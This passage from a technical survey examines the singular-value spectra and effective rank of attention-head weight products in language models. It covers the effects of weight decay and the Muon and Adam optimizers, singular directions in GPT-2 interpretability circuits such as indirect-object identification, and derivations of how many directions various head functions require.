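Kobayashi and colleagues also looked for signs of this process in the released 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For each head, they compared the nuclear norm of the product with half the sum of the squared norms of its factors and found that the two were nearly equal. The rows of $W_Q$ also had nearly the same norms as the corresponding rows of $W_K$, as did the rows of $W_V$ and the corresponding columns of $W_O$.

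A tight bound is consistent with rank reduction but doesn't measure it. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the identity matrix, the bound is exactly tight and the spectrum is flat. For two random Gaussian factors with Llama 2's dimensions and equal variance, the earlier random-matrix formula gives a nuclear norm of about 99 percent of the bound. Gradient flow without decay would keep the imbalance between two such factors at its small initial value. The Llama 2 result therefore shows that decay could act as a nuclear-norm penalty in this model, but not that it lowered the rank.

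Rotary position embeddings, which Llama 2 uses, also weaken the argument for query-key products, because they allow training to rebalance $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only within each rotary pair of coordinates. For a given set of products, the lowest penalty is generally

$$\lambda \sum_r \|W_Q^{(r)}\|\,\|W_K^{(r)}\|,$$

where $W_Q^{(r)}$ and $W_K^{(r)}$ are the two rows that belong to pair $r$. This still favors low rank, but it does so by emptying whole rotary pairs and not individual singular directions. The original argument applies unchanged to $W_{OV}$.

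### Larger models and stronger decay

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank measurement in more modern models. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models on 30 billion tokens, using eleven decay strengths from 0 to 1, and also trained several models with the Llama 2 architecture. They measured the same 95 percent pseudo rank but changed the decay strength for the whole model at once.

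Stronger decay again lowered the rank of both products, but by very different amounts. In the OLMo-2 models, a decay of 1.0 cut the rank of $W_{QK}$ roughly in half and left $W_{OV}$ close to full rank. If half of a head's directions hold 95 percent of the sum of its singular values, the other half are on average only a nineteenth as strong, so halving the rank is a large change in the spectrum. In the Llama models, the rank of $W_{OV}$ stayed about the same up to a decay of 1.0, then collapsed at the point where performance dropped sharply.

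The nuclear-norm argument doesn't predict this difference. Because both families use rotary embeddings, the argument applies most directly to $W_{OV}$, where the effect was weaker. One possible explanation is that more output-value directions reduce the loss by enough to outweigh the penalty. That would fit the truncation experiments in which output-value products tolerated fewer deletions, but Han and colleagues did not test it.

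They also disagree with Kobayashi and colleagues about the effect of the usual decay strength. In the OLMo-2 models, a decay of 0.1 left both products nearly full rank. Too little training probably doesn't explain this, because the released OLMo-2 1B model trained for much longer and is also nearly full rank. Batch size could contribute, since the OLMo-2 runs used about 2.1 million tokens per batch and the Pile runs used about 97,000. Larger batches average out more of the gradient noise, which lowers $s$ and with it the effective penalty $\lambda s$. If noise accounts for most of the gradient's size, the penalty would be almost five times weaker in the OLMo-2 runs. The two papers also differ in model size, architecture and learning rate, and neither varied batch size while measuring rank.

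The learning-rate schedule may also affect the rank. OLMo-2 models trained on 210 billion tokens with a weight decay of 0.1 had lower ranks than both the shorter runs and the released model. Han and colleagues suspect the schedule because the learning rate stayed constant for most of training in these models, whereas in the others it fell gradually along a cosine curve.

Among the OLMo-2 models trained on 30 billion tokens, the one with a weight decay of 0.6 had the lowest validation loss, even though its query-key products had a lower rank than those of the models with less decay. Stronger decay also improved results after further training on specific tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that lower-rank attention could be one reason, but they describe the evidence as correlational because decay also changed the models' internal representations and reduced overfitting.

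### Muon and Adam

The optimizer can change the spectrum in the opposite direction. Muon, introduced in 2024, keeps a running sum of past gradients for each weight matrix, takes the singular value decomposition $USV^\top$ of that sum, and uses $UV^\top$ as the update, so every nonzero singular value of the update is one. If the sum has two singular values, 10 and 0.1, an ordinary gradient step changes the first direction a hundred times as much as the second, while Muon changes both equally.

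Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compared Muon and Adam on a 160-million-parameter language model. Over ten random seeds, Muon produced flatter spectra than Adam in the value and output weights from the start of training. Adam's spectra fluctuated during training and varied much more from seed to seed. The measures included the exponentiated entropy over squared singular values and the share held by the ten strongest directions. The spectra of the query and key weights were also flatter with Muon.

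*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found the same difference in another small language model. The query, key and value matrices each had a higher stable rank and entropy with Muon throughout training.

These results mainly concern individual weight matrices, not products. If Muon makes the singular value spectra of both factors nearly flat, the product's spectrum can't be very steep, but a moderate rise in each factor's stable rank doesn't guarantee this. Computing $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ for every head in matched Muon and Adam runs would settle whether Muon also flattens the spectra of the products.

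A flatter query-key spectrum seems to bring little benefit by itself. After 10,000 steps, Wang and colleagues' model reached a validation loss of 3.924 with Adam and 3.565 with Muon. Using Muon only for the query and key weights lowered the loss to 3.893, about 9 percent of the full improvement. Using Muon only for the value and output weights lowered the loss to 3.764, or 45 percent of the improvement. Muon's advantage doesn't imply that query-key products need a high effective rank.

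The optimizer's effect on rank also depends on the task. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that AdamW sharply reduced stable rank in a small language model trained on Shakespeare, while Muon preserved it. In an image classifier with a matching architecture and training budget, AdamW caused no such collapse and did better than Muon.

Muon's flat spectra come mainly from equalizing the largest singular values of each update. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) tests versions of the optimizer that equalize only the singular values above or below a threshold. Equalizing the large ones did more to keep the weight spectra stable, because it stopped a few directions from dominating the update.

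The same paper shows that low rank under AdamW can reflect unfinished training as well as weight decay. The output projections in its models start at zero, so the output-value product $W_{OV}$ starts with rank zero and gains rank during training. With AdamW, the projections were still gaining rank when training ended.

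## What single singular directions do in known circuits

Effective rank counts a head's singular directions but doesn't show what each one does. Interpretability researchers learn this by studying the individual directions of heads whose function they already know. Most of this work uses one task in GPT-2 small, where a head often relies on only a few of its 64 query-key or output-value directions.

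### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. GPT-2 small picks the right name about 80 percent of the time, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains this behavior with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. A circuit is a set of components that perform a task together.

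Four kinds of head matter here. Researchers write 9.6 for head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

- Duplicate-token heads, such as 3.0, detect that "John" has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) pick up this information and write a signal at the last word, "to", that steers later heads away from "John".
- Name movers, including 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend from "to" to one of the names and copy it to the output. Because of the inhibition signal, they usually copy "Mary".
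- Previous-token heads, such as 4.11, attend to the token just before the current one.

### One logit as a sum of terms

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split each attention logit in this circuit into one term per singular direction of $W_{QK}$:

$$\frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{k=1}^{d_h} \sigma_k\, a_k\, b_k, \qquad a_k = x_i^\top u_k, \quad b_k = v_k^\top x_j.$$

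The table works through an invented pair of tokens for which only four of a head's 64 directions contribute.

| Direction | $\sigma_k$ | Query component $a_k$ | Key component $b_k$ | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.5 | −1 | −4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 36 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 1.5 | −6 |

The terms sum to 36, and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives a logit of 4.5. Direction 1 has the largest singular value, but it lowers the logit for this pair.

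Franco and Crovella decide which directions a head uses by discarding as noise the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less. In the example, −4, 10 and −6 sum to zero, so only direction 2 remains. They applied this rule to 256 indirect-object prompts, wherever a head placed more than half its attention on a single token other than the first. The rule usually left 20 directions or fewer, and often just two or three. It also left few directions on the first 21 tokens of 256 texts from the Pile.

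These counts are less impressive than they look, because the rule also keeps few terms when the terms are random. If the 64 terms were independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, and their sum were one standard deviation above zero, the rule would keep about four of them. At two standard deviations it would keep about nine. Products of two random components have heavier tails than a Gaussian, which would lower the counts further. The rule can also leave out terms that matter. In the example, deleting direction 3, which the rule leaves out as noise, would lower the logit from 4.5 to 3.25.

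The better evidence is that a head tends to use the same directions across prompts, which random terms would not do. Head 8.6 consistently used about six directions. Head 9.9 used more, with 12 directions appearing in at least 100 cases, and 4.11 used mainly one. Head 3.0 spread its logits over a broad set. When these heads were not attending strongly to a token, they used a completely different set of directions, which was also small and consistent.

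Franco and Crovella attribute the sparsity to the residual vectors, which have large components along only some of the singular directions, rather than to a low-rank $W_{QK}$.

### Following signals from head to head

The directions a head uses can also reveal which earlier heads it depends on. Every earlier head adds a vector to the residual stream, and most of these vectors overlap at least slightly with whatever a later head reads. Franco and Crovella therefore measured only the overlap with the directions that remained after their noise rule. For an earlier head that adds the vector $o$ to the attending token, the contribution is

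$$c = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k^\top o,$$

where $S$ is the set of remaining directions. For the attended token, $v_k$ replaces $u_k$. They kept the fewest earlier heads that supplied at least 70 percent of the total, then repeated the procedure on each of those heads.

With all 64 directions, many heads seemed to influence name mover 9.9, and the known relationships did not stand out. Three of the four S-inhibition heads stood out with only the selected directions. Starting from three name movers and keeping only the most frequent connections, the method found 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 heads from the original circuit that such a trace could reach. It also found active heads that earlier work had not discussed, such as 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6.

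Franco and Crovella then tested the connections by subtracting an earlier head's output along the selected directions, or adding it a second time, and measuring the gap between the model's scores for the two names. Subtracting this signal almost always narrowed the gap, and adding it widened the gap. The typical change altered the length of the residual vector by less than 1 percent, so the model is very sensitive to these directions.

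The control interventions used the same number of randomly chosen directions from outside the selected set. They may not have made changes of the same size, so some of the difference could arise because the earlier heads write more strongly along the selected directions. In one exception, removing signals at the input of head 9.6 lowered its attention to the traced token, as expected, but improved the model's answers, so a signal can control a head's attention without helping with the task.

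### The same head with different signals

A follow-up, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), replaced the noise rule with a test on the attention weight. Its method, ACC++, estimates how much each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction raises the attention weight, then removes the most important pairs one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. Because ACC++ measures the effect after the softmax, a term that raises all the logits equally no longer counts.

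On indirect-object prompts, this reduced the average GPT-2 small circuit from 639 connections to 154. Most signals used a single singular direction on this task and two others. This counts only the directions that must be removed to stop the head from attending, so more directions may contribute. In the earlier example, if removing direction 2 were enough to cross the threshold, the method would never reach direction 3.

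The method also works for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, which use rotary position embeddings. Franco, Rohr and colleagues apply the rotation to the residual vectors instead of the matrix, so they need only one $W_{QK}$ for all distances. This matrix has the same singular directions as the distance-zero product.

Tracing each prompt separately showed that GPT-2 small's circuits for the task fell into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object or the subject came first. Head 9.9 appeared in both, but the signals it received at the last word pointed in partly opposite directions in the two groups.

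In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labeling procedure described as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 wrote the matching signal at "to", which led head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". When the indirect object was the first of the two names, this signal would have pointed to the wrong name, and the model relied on more general signals about sentence structure.

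In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped more by prompt wording than by name order. In mGPT, a multilingual model, they grouped first by name order and then by language, even though the four languages shared many heads.

The labels are less certain than the groupings, because a language model both wrote and judged them. A signal counted as interpretable if, in a statistical test, its label fit its strongest examples better than it fit random text, so even an incomplete label could pass. The share of interpretable signals was 63 percent in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B.

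### Narrow channels from one head to the next

Output-value products show a similar pattern. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) examines how the S-inhibition heads pass their signal to the name mover 9.9. It starts with the composition score, which measures how strongly two heads are connected. The score was too noisy to pick out pairs known to interact when it was applied to whole heads.

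It worked much better on single singular directions. If one direction of the earlier head writes along the unit vector $u$, its composition score with the attending side of a later head is

$$\frac{\|\sigma\, v u^\top W_{QK}\|}{\|\sigma\, v u^\top\|\;\|W_{QK}\|} = \frac{\|u^\top W_{QK}\|}{\|W_{QK}\|}.$$

The singular value $\sigma$ cancels, so the score depends on where the direction writes, not on its strength. A random direction in GPT-2 small scores about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$. In head 8.6, one direction scored five standard deviations above the average of the head's directions. The other S-inhibition heads also had a single dominant direction, and the duplicate-token head 3.0 communicated with them through two directions.

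Merullo and colleagues tested these channels by setting one singular value to zero at a time. They measured head 9.9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. Removing the direction with the highest composition score usually lowered this difference by 7 to 14 percent, although removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. This drop is large for one direction out of 64, but most of the inhibition remained, partly because the other heads still contributed their own signals.

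Merullo and colleagues also tested what the signal contains by replacing the output of head 8.10 with a vector along one of its singular directions and varying the vector's length and sign. At one end of the range, head 9.9 attended less to the first name, and at the other end it attended less to the second. This happened whichever name was the subject, so the direction encodes a position in the sentence and not a particular name.

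The channel's small size may also limit what the model can do. When recalling items from a list, GPT-2 small indexes them by their positions in a three-dimensional space. Merullo and colleagues argue that longer lists crowd this space, which would explain why the model makes more mistakes on them. Changing the representations or the weights along these channels often improved accuracy by more than 20 percent.

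They also looked for such a narrow channel between previous-token heads and induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in a text. The previous-token head's signal affects the induction head's keys, but no one- or two-dimensional channel explained this effect.

### Learning which directions a task needs

These studies start from particular heads. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, instead searched the whole of GPT-2 small at once. They gave every singular direction a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1, kept the model's weights fixed, and trained the masks to minimize

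$$\text{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_m\big) + \lambda \sum_k m_k.$$

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions $p$ and the masked model's predictions $p_m$. The second term pushes masks toward zero, so a direction remains only if it helps reproduce the original predictions.

The experiment used the indirect-object task and two others. In one, the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt, as in "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13". In the other, it must give a pronoun, as in "So David is a really great friend, isn't". The masks covered the query-key products, the output-value products and the MLP weights, about 37,000 directions in total. The table gives the share of directions with a mask above 0.01, the accuracy, and how often the masked model's prediction exactly matched the original's.

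| Task | Directions kept | Approximate number | Accuracy, masked and original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 3,200 | 70% and 79% | 77% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 1,800 | Not reported | 33% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 1,200 | 75% and 77% | 86% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect on performance as minimal, which fits the pronoun task but not the other two. On the year task, the masked model matches the original's prediction only a third of the time, although many years are correct answers, so a different prediction can still be right. The shares also don't give the rank of a typical head, because they combine attention directions with MLP directions, and heads inside the circuit with heads outside it.

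A zero mask deletes a direction from a query-key product, but in an output-value product or an MLP it replaces the direction's input with activations from a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer. The direction still writes to the residual stream, but without the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Removing 95 percent of directions in this way is therefore much milder than the truncation of output-value products in earlier experiments.

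The strongest output-value direction of head 11.7 has a singular value of 22, far above those of the other gender-related directions, and it promotes words such as "her" and "herself". But its mask on the pronoun task is almost zero. It activates about equally for male and female names (0.755 and 0.774), so it can't help choose between "he" and "she". The masks identify directions that separate the answers on one task. These directions need not be strong, and they may also be active on other tasks.

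Ahmad and colleagues showed that some directions can control which pronoun the model predicts. They replaced the activations of the gender directions with the average activations for the opposite gender. This changed 84 percent of the "he" predictions to "she" for prompts about men, but only 5 percent of the "she" predictions to "he" for prompts about women. When they also multiplied the signal by five, every prediction flipped in both groups, but the amplified signal is outside the range the model normally produces.

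### Three functions in one name mover

Head 9.6 copies names, but Ahmad and colleagues found query-key directions in it with at least three different functions.

- Direction 1, the strongest, responds to the first token of a text, whatever it is. The response is 20 to 25 times larger than for later tokens.
- Direction 7 separates names from actions. Names such as "Jerry" and "Kevin" add 3.5 to the score on average, and verbs such as "went" and "gave" subtract 4.4.
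- Direction 28 responds to names, and usually more to their first mention. "Kevin" scores 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second.

The label for direction 28 is only approximate, since "and" scores between 2.9 and 3.9, higher than the second "Kevin". Some other labels are weaker. Ahmad and colleagues say that direction 20 of head 10.0 favors the indirect object and that this closely mirrors the model's success rate. But the direction favors the indirect object in only 54 to 59 percent of cases, slightly better than guessing between two names and well below the model's 79 percent success rate.

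A direction can also respond clearly without being necessary for the task. In head 9.1, on the year task, direction 26 gave its highest score to the relevant year in 91 percent of prompts, yet its mask was close to zero. It is probably redundant, because several other directions in the same head pick out the year.

Directions 7 and 28 are also far down the list of singular values. Truncating head 9.6 to its six strongest query-key directions would remove both but keep the one that detects the first token. In general, the directions Ahmad and colleagues selected reproduced the model's behavior much better than the same number of the strongest directions.

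### Few directions on one task, many in the whole head

None of this makes 9.6 a low-rank head. Let $K_t$ be the set of singular directions that a head uses on task $t$. The number it uses across all tasks is the size of the union of these sets, which can be anywhere in the range

$$\max_t |K_t| \;\le\; \Big|\bigcup_t K_t\Big| \;\le\; \sum_t |K_t|.$$

If a head uses the same two directions on every task, the largest set of directions it uses on any task and the union of those sets both have size two. If it uses a different pair on each of 32 tasks, with no overlap, it needs all 64 directions, and their singular values could all be equal. An experiment on one task would find only two of them. Removing the other 62 would preserve the head's behavior on that task but destroy it on the other 31.

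The available evidence suggests that many heads are closer to the second case. Head 9.9 receives different signals when two names swap places, and heads in mGPT receive different signals in different languages. Heads also use different directions depending on whether they attend strongly to a token. But some directions serve several tasks. For example, direction 1 of head 9.6 responds to the first token regardless of the task.

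A few directions per head may be enough for one kind of sentence but not for ordinary text, which is consistent with results from earlier sections. The typical query-key product in GPT-2 small has a spectrum close to a random head's, although its logits on a single passage vary mostly along two directions. In GPT-2 XL, keeping only the 16 strongest directions of each product badly damaged predictions on general text.

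Researchers could directly measure the union of directions a head uses. Ahmad and colleagues already have separate masks for three tasks in the same model, so comparing them head by head would show how much they overlap. A more general test would trace a head on thousands of ordinary texts and plot the cumulative number of different directions it uses. The curve would level off early for a low-rank head and keep rising toward 64 for a head with many functions. The counts on the Pile are similar, but each covers only one pair of tokens.

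### Are singular directions the right units?

The number of terms counted for one pair of tokens also depends on the choice of basis. The logit is the dot product of a query and a key, so if we rotate the coordinates to put the first axis along the query, the sum has only one nonzero term for any head. Sparsity is therefore informative only if one fixed basis makes the sums sparse for many different pairs. Singular directions do this only if they line up with the features that the model represents.

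In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when this alignment occurs. They trained a small model in which every feature is a known direction and an attention head has to respond to certain pairs of features. With 20 features in 10 dimensions and one pair to detect, the head developed a single large singular value, and its singular vectors matched the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs, the singular vectors matched all 20 pairs, and more important pairs had larger singular values.

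This is surprising because singular vectors are always orthogonal, while features need not be. In the toy model, training made the relevant features nearly orthogonal to the others. This is harder in a real model. GPT-2 small's 144 heads and its MLPs all share one residual stream, and features that are orthogonal for one head may overlap with those that another head uses.

A two-dimensional example shows what happens if the features do overlap. Suppose a head links tokens that share either of two equally important features, $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$:

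$$W_{QK} = f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 1.6 and 0.4. The first singular direction, $(2, 1)/\sqrt5$, lies halfway between the two features, so it responds equally to both. The second, $(1, -2)/\sqrt5$, responds to the difference between them. For two tokens that both contain only $f_1$, the score is $1.28 + 0.08 = 1.36$. This sum is sparse, with 94 percent coming from the first direction, even though that direction is not a feature.

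The effective rank of this matrix, measured by participation ratio, is 1.12, although the head responds to two equally important features. Overlapping features can therefore make a head look more specialized than it is. For the same reason, the sparse sums that Franco, Loughridge and Crovella treat as evidence of alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia are consistent with alignment but don't establish it.

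Overlap causes a different problem when the head has to detect only one feature. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella prove that the trained $W_{QK}$ then has rank one, with its query-side vector proportional to

$$\Sigma^{-1} f_1, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_n f_n f_n^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all the features that can appear in the attending token. For the two features above, this gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is at right angles to $f_2$ and about 37 degrees away from $f_1$. The head detects $f_1$ while ignoring $f_2$, but it does so by reading along a direction that differs from $f_1$ itself. An analyst who assumed that the singular vector was the feature would get the direction wrong even though the head works perfectly.

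The counts are also less certain when a head's spectrum is flat, as it is for most query-key products in GPT-2 small, because the individual singular directions are then poorly determined. This limitation affects the masks in *Beyond Components*, which can scale the singular directions but not rotate them, so a feature that lies between two directions requires both. Ahmad and colleagues suggest letting the directions shift slightly during the search.

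*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key matrices separately into subcomponents, instead of using singular directions of their product, and measures how strongly each query subcomponent interacts with each key subcomponent. One query subcomponent in layer 1 activates strongly on forms of the verb "to be", but it often has no effect on the model's output because an earlier token must also activate a key subcomponent that interacts with it. A singular direction likewise needs both its query and key sides to be active, but singular value decomposition pairs each query direction with exactly one key direction. A query subcomponent can interact with several key subcomponents, so one feature of the attending token can match several features of earlier tokens.

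## Which functions need few directions, and what low-rank heads do

A head that always attends to the first token should need fewer singular directions than a head that finds an earlier copy of any word, because its task is simpler. The counts in the next two subsections are derived from the logit and output formulas, not measured. They estimate the fewest directions that would work in practice. A trained head can have many more, because training may leave unused directions in place.

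### Derivation: choosing where to attend

A head needs one query-key direction to attend to the first token. Suppose every residual vector has the same component $a$ along a unit vector $u$, and only the first token has a component $b$ along $v$. With $W_{QK} = \sigma u v^\top$, the first token gets the logit $\sigma a b/\sqrt{d_h}$ and every other token gets zero. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a logit of 11.5 puts 99 percent of the attention on the first token.

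Attending to the previous token takes more directions if the residual stream holds the positions. Suppose the model encodes position $m$ as a point $(\cos\omega m, \sin\omega m)$ on a circle, with one circle for each frequency $\omega$. The head can turn the query's point back by one step and compare it with each key's point:

$$\cos\big(\omega(i-1-j)\big) = \cos\omega(i-1)\cos\omega j + \sin\omega(i-1)\sin\omega j.$$

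This score is highest at $j = i-1$, and its two terms use two equally strong singular directions. One frequency is rarely enough. With $\omega = 1$, the previous token scores 1, but the token 44 positions earlier scores 0.9998. Adding a second circle with $\omega = 0.1$ raises the previous token's score to 2 and leaves the other token at 0.69. A single slow wave would avoid these near-repeats, but neighboring tokens would score almost the same, and the head would need enormous logits to separate them. A practical head therefore needs at least two frequencies, or four directions. The same is true for learned position vectors, like those in GPT-2, if they follow similar waves.

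With rotary position embeddings, one direction is enough. Let $W_Q = q u^\top$ and $W_K = k v^\top$, where every residual vector has a component of 1 along both $u$ and $v$. Every token then has the same query $q$ and the same key $k$, and only the rotation distinguishes them:

$$W_Q^\top R_D W_K = (q^\top R_D k)\; u v^\top.$$

This matrix has rank at most one at every distance $D$. With suitable $q$ and $k$, each rotary pair contributes a cosine that is highest at $D = -1$. With $d_h = 128$, the original frequencies and equal weight on all 64 pairs, the unscaled score is 64 for the previous token and about 62.1 for the tokens on either side of it. For other choices of $q$ and $k$, $q^\top k$ can be zero, and the usual $W_{QK}$ would then contain no information about the head's positional pattern.

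Matching needs many more directions. Suppose a head has to attend to an earlier copy of the current token, whatever that token is. Giving each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary its own orthogonal direction would take about that many directions. The head needs far fewer if each token has a code in an $r$-dimensional space and the codes can overlap slightly. If the codes are random unit vectors, a token's score is 1 with its own copy and typically about $1/\sqrt r$ in magnitude with any other token.

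The table shows results for a text with one match and 1,000 other tokens, where a score of 1 corresponds to a logit of 12.

| Directions $r$ | Highest score among the other tokens | Attention on the match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 0.99 | about 5% |
| 16 | about 0.69 | about 79% |
| 64 | about 0.38 | about 98% |

A matching head that works with ordinary logits needs roughly 16 directions or more, all of similar strength, so its effective rank should be high by any measure. In exact arithmetic, two directions would be enough because the whole vocabulary could sit on one circle, but the scores of neighboring tokens would then differ by less than one part in a hundred million.

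### Derivation: choosing what to write

A head that always writes the same signal needs only one output-value direction. If $W_{OV} = \sigma u v^\top$, the head adds a multiple of $u$ to the residual stream whatever it reads. The signal is useful only if what the head reads varies along $v$. For example, a duplicate-token head could attend to the first token by default and to an earlier copy when there is one. If the first token has no component along $v$ and the others do, the output along $u$ indicates whether a copy exists.

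Copying an arbitrary token is the same problem as matching one, because the output has to preserve which token the head attended to. The same overlapping codes work, with roughly the same number of directions. A head can therefore need few directions in one product and many in the other.

| Function | Query-key directions | Output-value directions |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to the first token and write a fixed signal | 1 | 1 |
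| Copy the previous token | 4 or more, or 1 with rotary positions | 16 or more |
| Signal that the current token is a duplicate | 16 or more | 1 |
| Induction: find what followed an earlier copy, and copy it | 16 or more | 16 or more |

An ideal previous-token head in a rotary model, for example, would have the lowest possible query-key rank and a high output-value rank.

### The eigenvalue test for copying

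Researchers usually detect copying heads by their eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output-value product by the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ on the left and its embedding matrix $W_E$ on the right. The resulting matrix, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, gives the change in every output token's score when the head attends to a given token. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), they summarize how much the head copies by counting this matrix's positive real eigenvalues.

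An eigenvector of this matrix is a mixture of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of the same mixture. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises the mixture's own scores, which is copying, and if it is negative, the head suppresses what it attends to. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, each of which is the effect of attending to a token on that token's own score. The matrix has over 50,000 rows in GPT-2 small, but the head dimension limits it to at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues.

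*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) applies the same idea to the query-key side. It sums the eigenvalues of the matrix that compares the current token with the token before the attended one, then scales the sum by how closely an earlier head resembles an ideal previous-token head. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses eigenvalues to identify the first head of a one-layer, two-head model as a copying head.

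These tests don't measure rank, as four simple output-value products show. Here $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and $I_{64}$ is a matrix that preserves 64 dimensions of the residual stream and removes the rest.

| $W_{OV}$ | Nonzero eigenvalues | Nonzero singular values |
|---|---|---|
| $I_{64}$ | 64 of them, all 1 | 64 of them, all 1 |
| $-I_{64}$ | 64 of them, all −1 | 64 of them, all 1 |
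| $uu^\top$ | One, equal to 1 | One, equal to 1 |
| $uv^\top$ | None | One, equal to 1 |

The first two heads have the same spectrum but opposite effects. The first and third both have only positive nonzero eigenvalues, but one has rank 64 and the other rank 1. The number of positive eigenvalues is a lower bound on the exact rank, but this bound is of little use because the exact rank of a trained head is almost always $d_h$.

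Positive eigenvalues don't even guarantee copying for every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own score by 1.

### A specialized head that needs many directions

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the token it attends to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) calculated how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change the scores of all tokens. For 84.70 percent of the vocabulary, the attended token's own score was among the ten that fell most. For 98.86 percent, its change was in the lowest 5 percent.

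A single output-value direction can't produce this result. It changes the scores of all output tokens in fixed proportions, and the attended token determines only the size and sign of the change. Each sign can put only one fixed 5 percent of tokens in the lowest 5 percent, so one direction could suppress at most 10 percent of the vocabulary to that degree.

For a rough estimate of how many directions the head needs, suppose each token has a random Gaussian code in $r$ dimensions and the head subtracts the code of the token it attends to. About 19 equally strong directions would reproduce the 84.70 percent, and about 10 would reproduce the 98.86 percent. Real tokens are less distinct than random codes because the vocabulary contains many near-duplicates, such as a word with and without a capital letter, which would probably increase the number needed.

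This estimate concerns the head's effect on tokens. $W_{OV}$ could still have a low stable rank if it also had one very strong direction that does something else. But the estimate shows that one operation can require many directions when it has to work on almost any token.

Head 10.7 also has several labels. It is a negative name mover in the indirect-object circuit, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* notes its high induction score. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* lists it among the heads that support a true answer over a false statement in the prompt. Copy suppression could explain two of these roles, since suppressing a name and suppressing a false answer both lower the score of a token that has already appeared.

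### What spectra show about head types

Some evidence fits the derived counts. In the indirect-object experiments, the previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one query-key direction, while the duplicate-token head 3.0, which has to match arbitrary tokens, used a broad set. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) supports the distinction behind those counts by splitting each attention logit into a positional part and a content part. It finds that the positional part mostly determines attention to neighboring tokens, while the content part determines attention to identical tokens and to the tokens that induction heads copy.

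The largest comparison of spectra by head type, which covers retrieval heads and streaming heads, suggests the opposite of what the derivation predicts. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes retrieval heads as a small group that copies needed information from far back in the text, and streaming heads as the majority that attend locally. Streaming heads also tend to attend to the first few tokens. The derivation predicts that streaming heads need few query-key directions and retrieval heads need many.

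Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Autonomy-of-Heads*. They computed Roy and Vetterli's entropy measure for $W_{QK}$, averaged it over the heads that share a key matrix, and ranked these groups of heads within each layer. They kept full attention in the half with the lowest effective rank and limited the other half to the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. The table gives average scores on LongBench, a set of 21 long-text tasks.

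| Model | All heads keep full attention | Lowest-rank half keeps it | Random half keeps it | Highest-rank half keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.94 | 34.95 | 25.57 | 23.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.10 | 38.78 | 29.53 | 21.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.65 | 47.55 | 30.89 | 23.31 |

Heads with a lower effective rank also attended farther back on average. When Llama 3.1 8B had to find a passkey hidden in a 32,000-token text, restricting the low-rank heads first quickly destroyed its accuracy, while restricting the high-rank heads first had little effect. Inserting the rotary rotation for token distances up to 128,000 barely changed the ranking of heads by effective rank, with rank correlations above 0.98.

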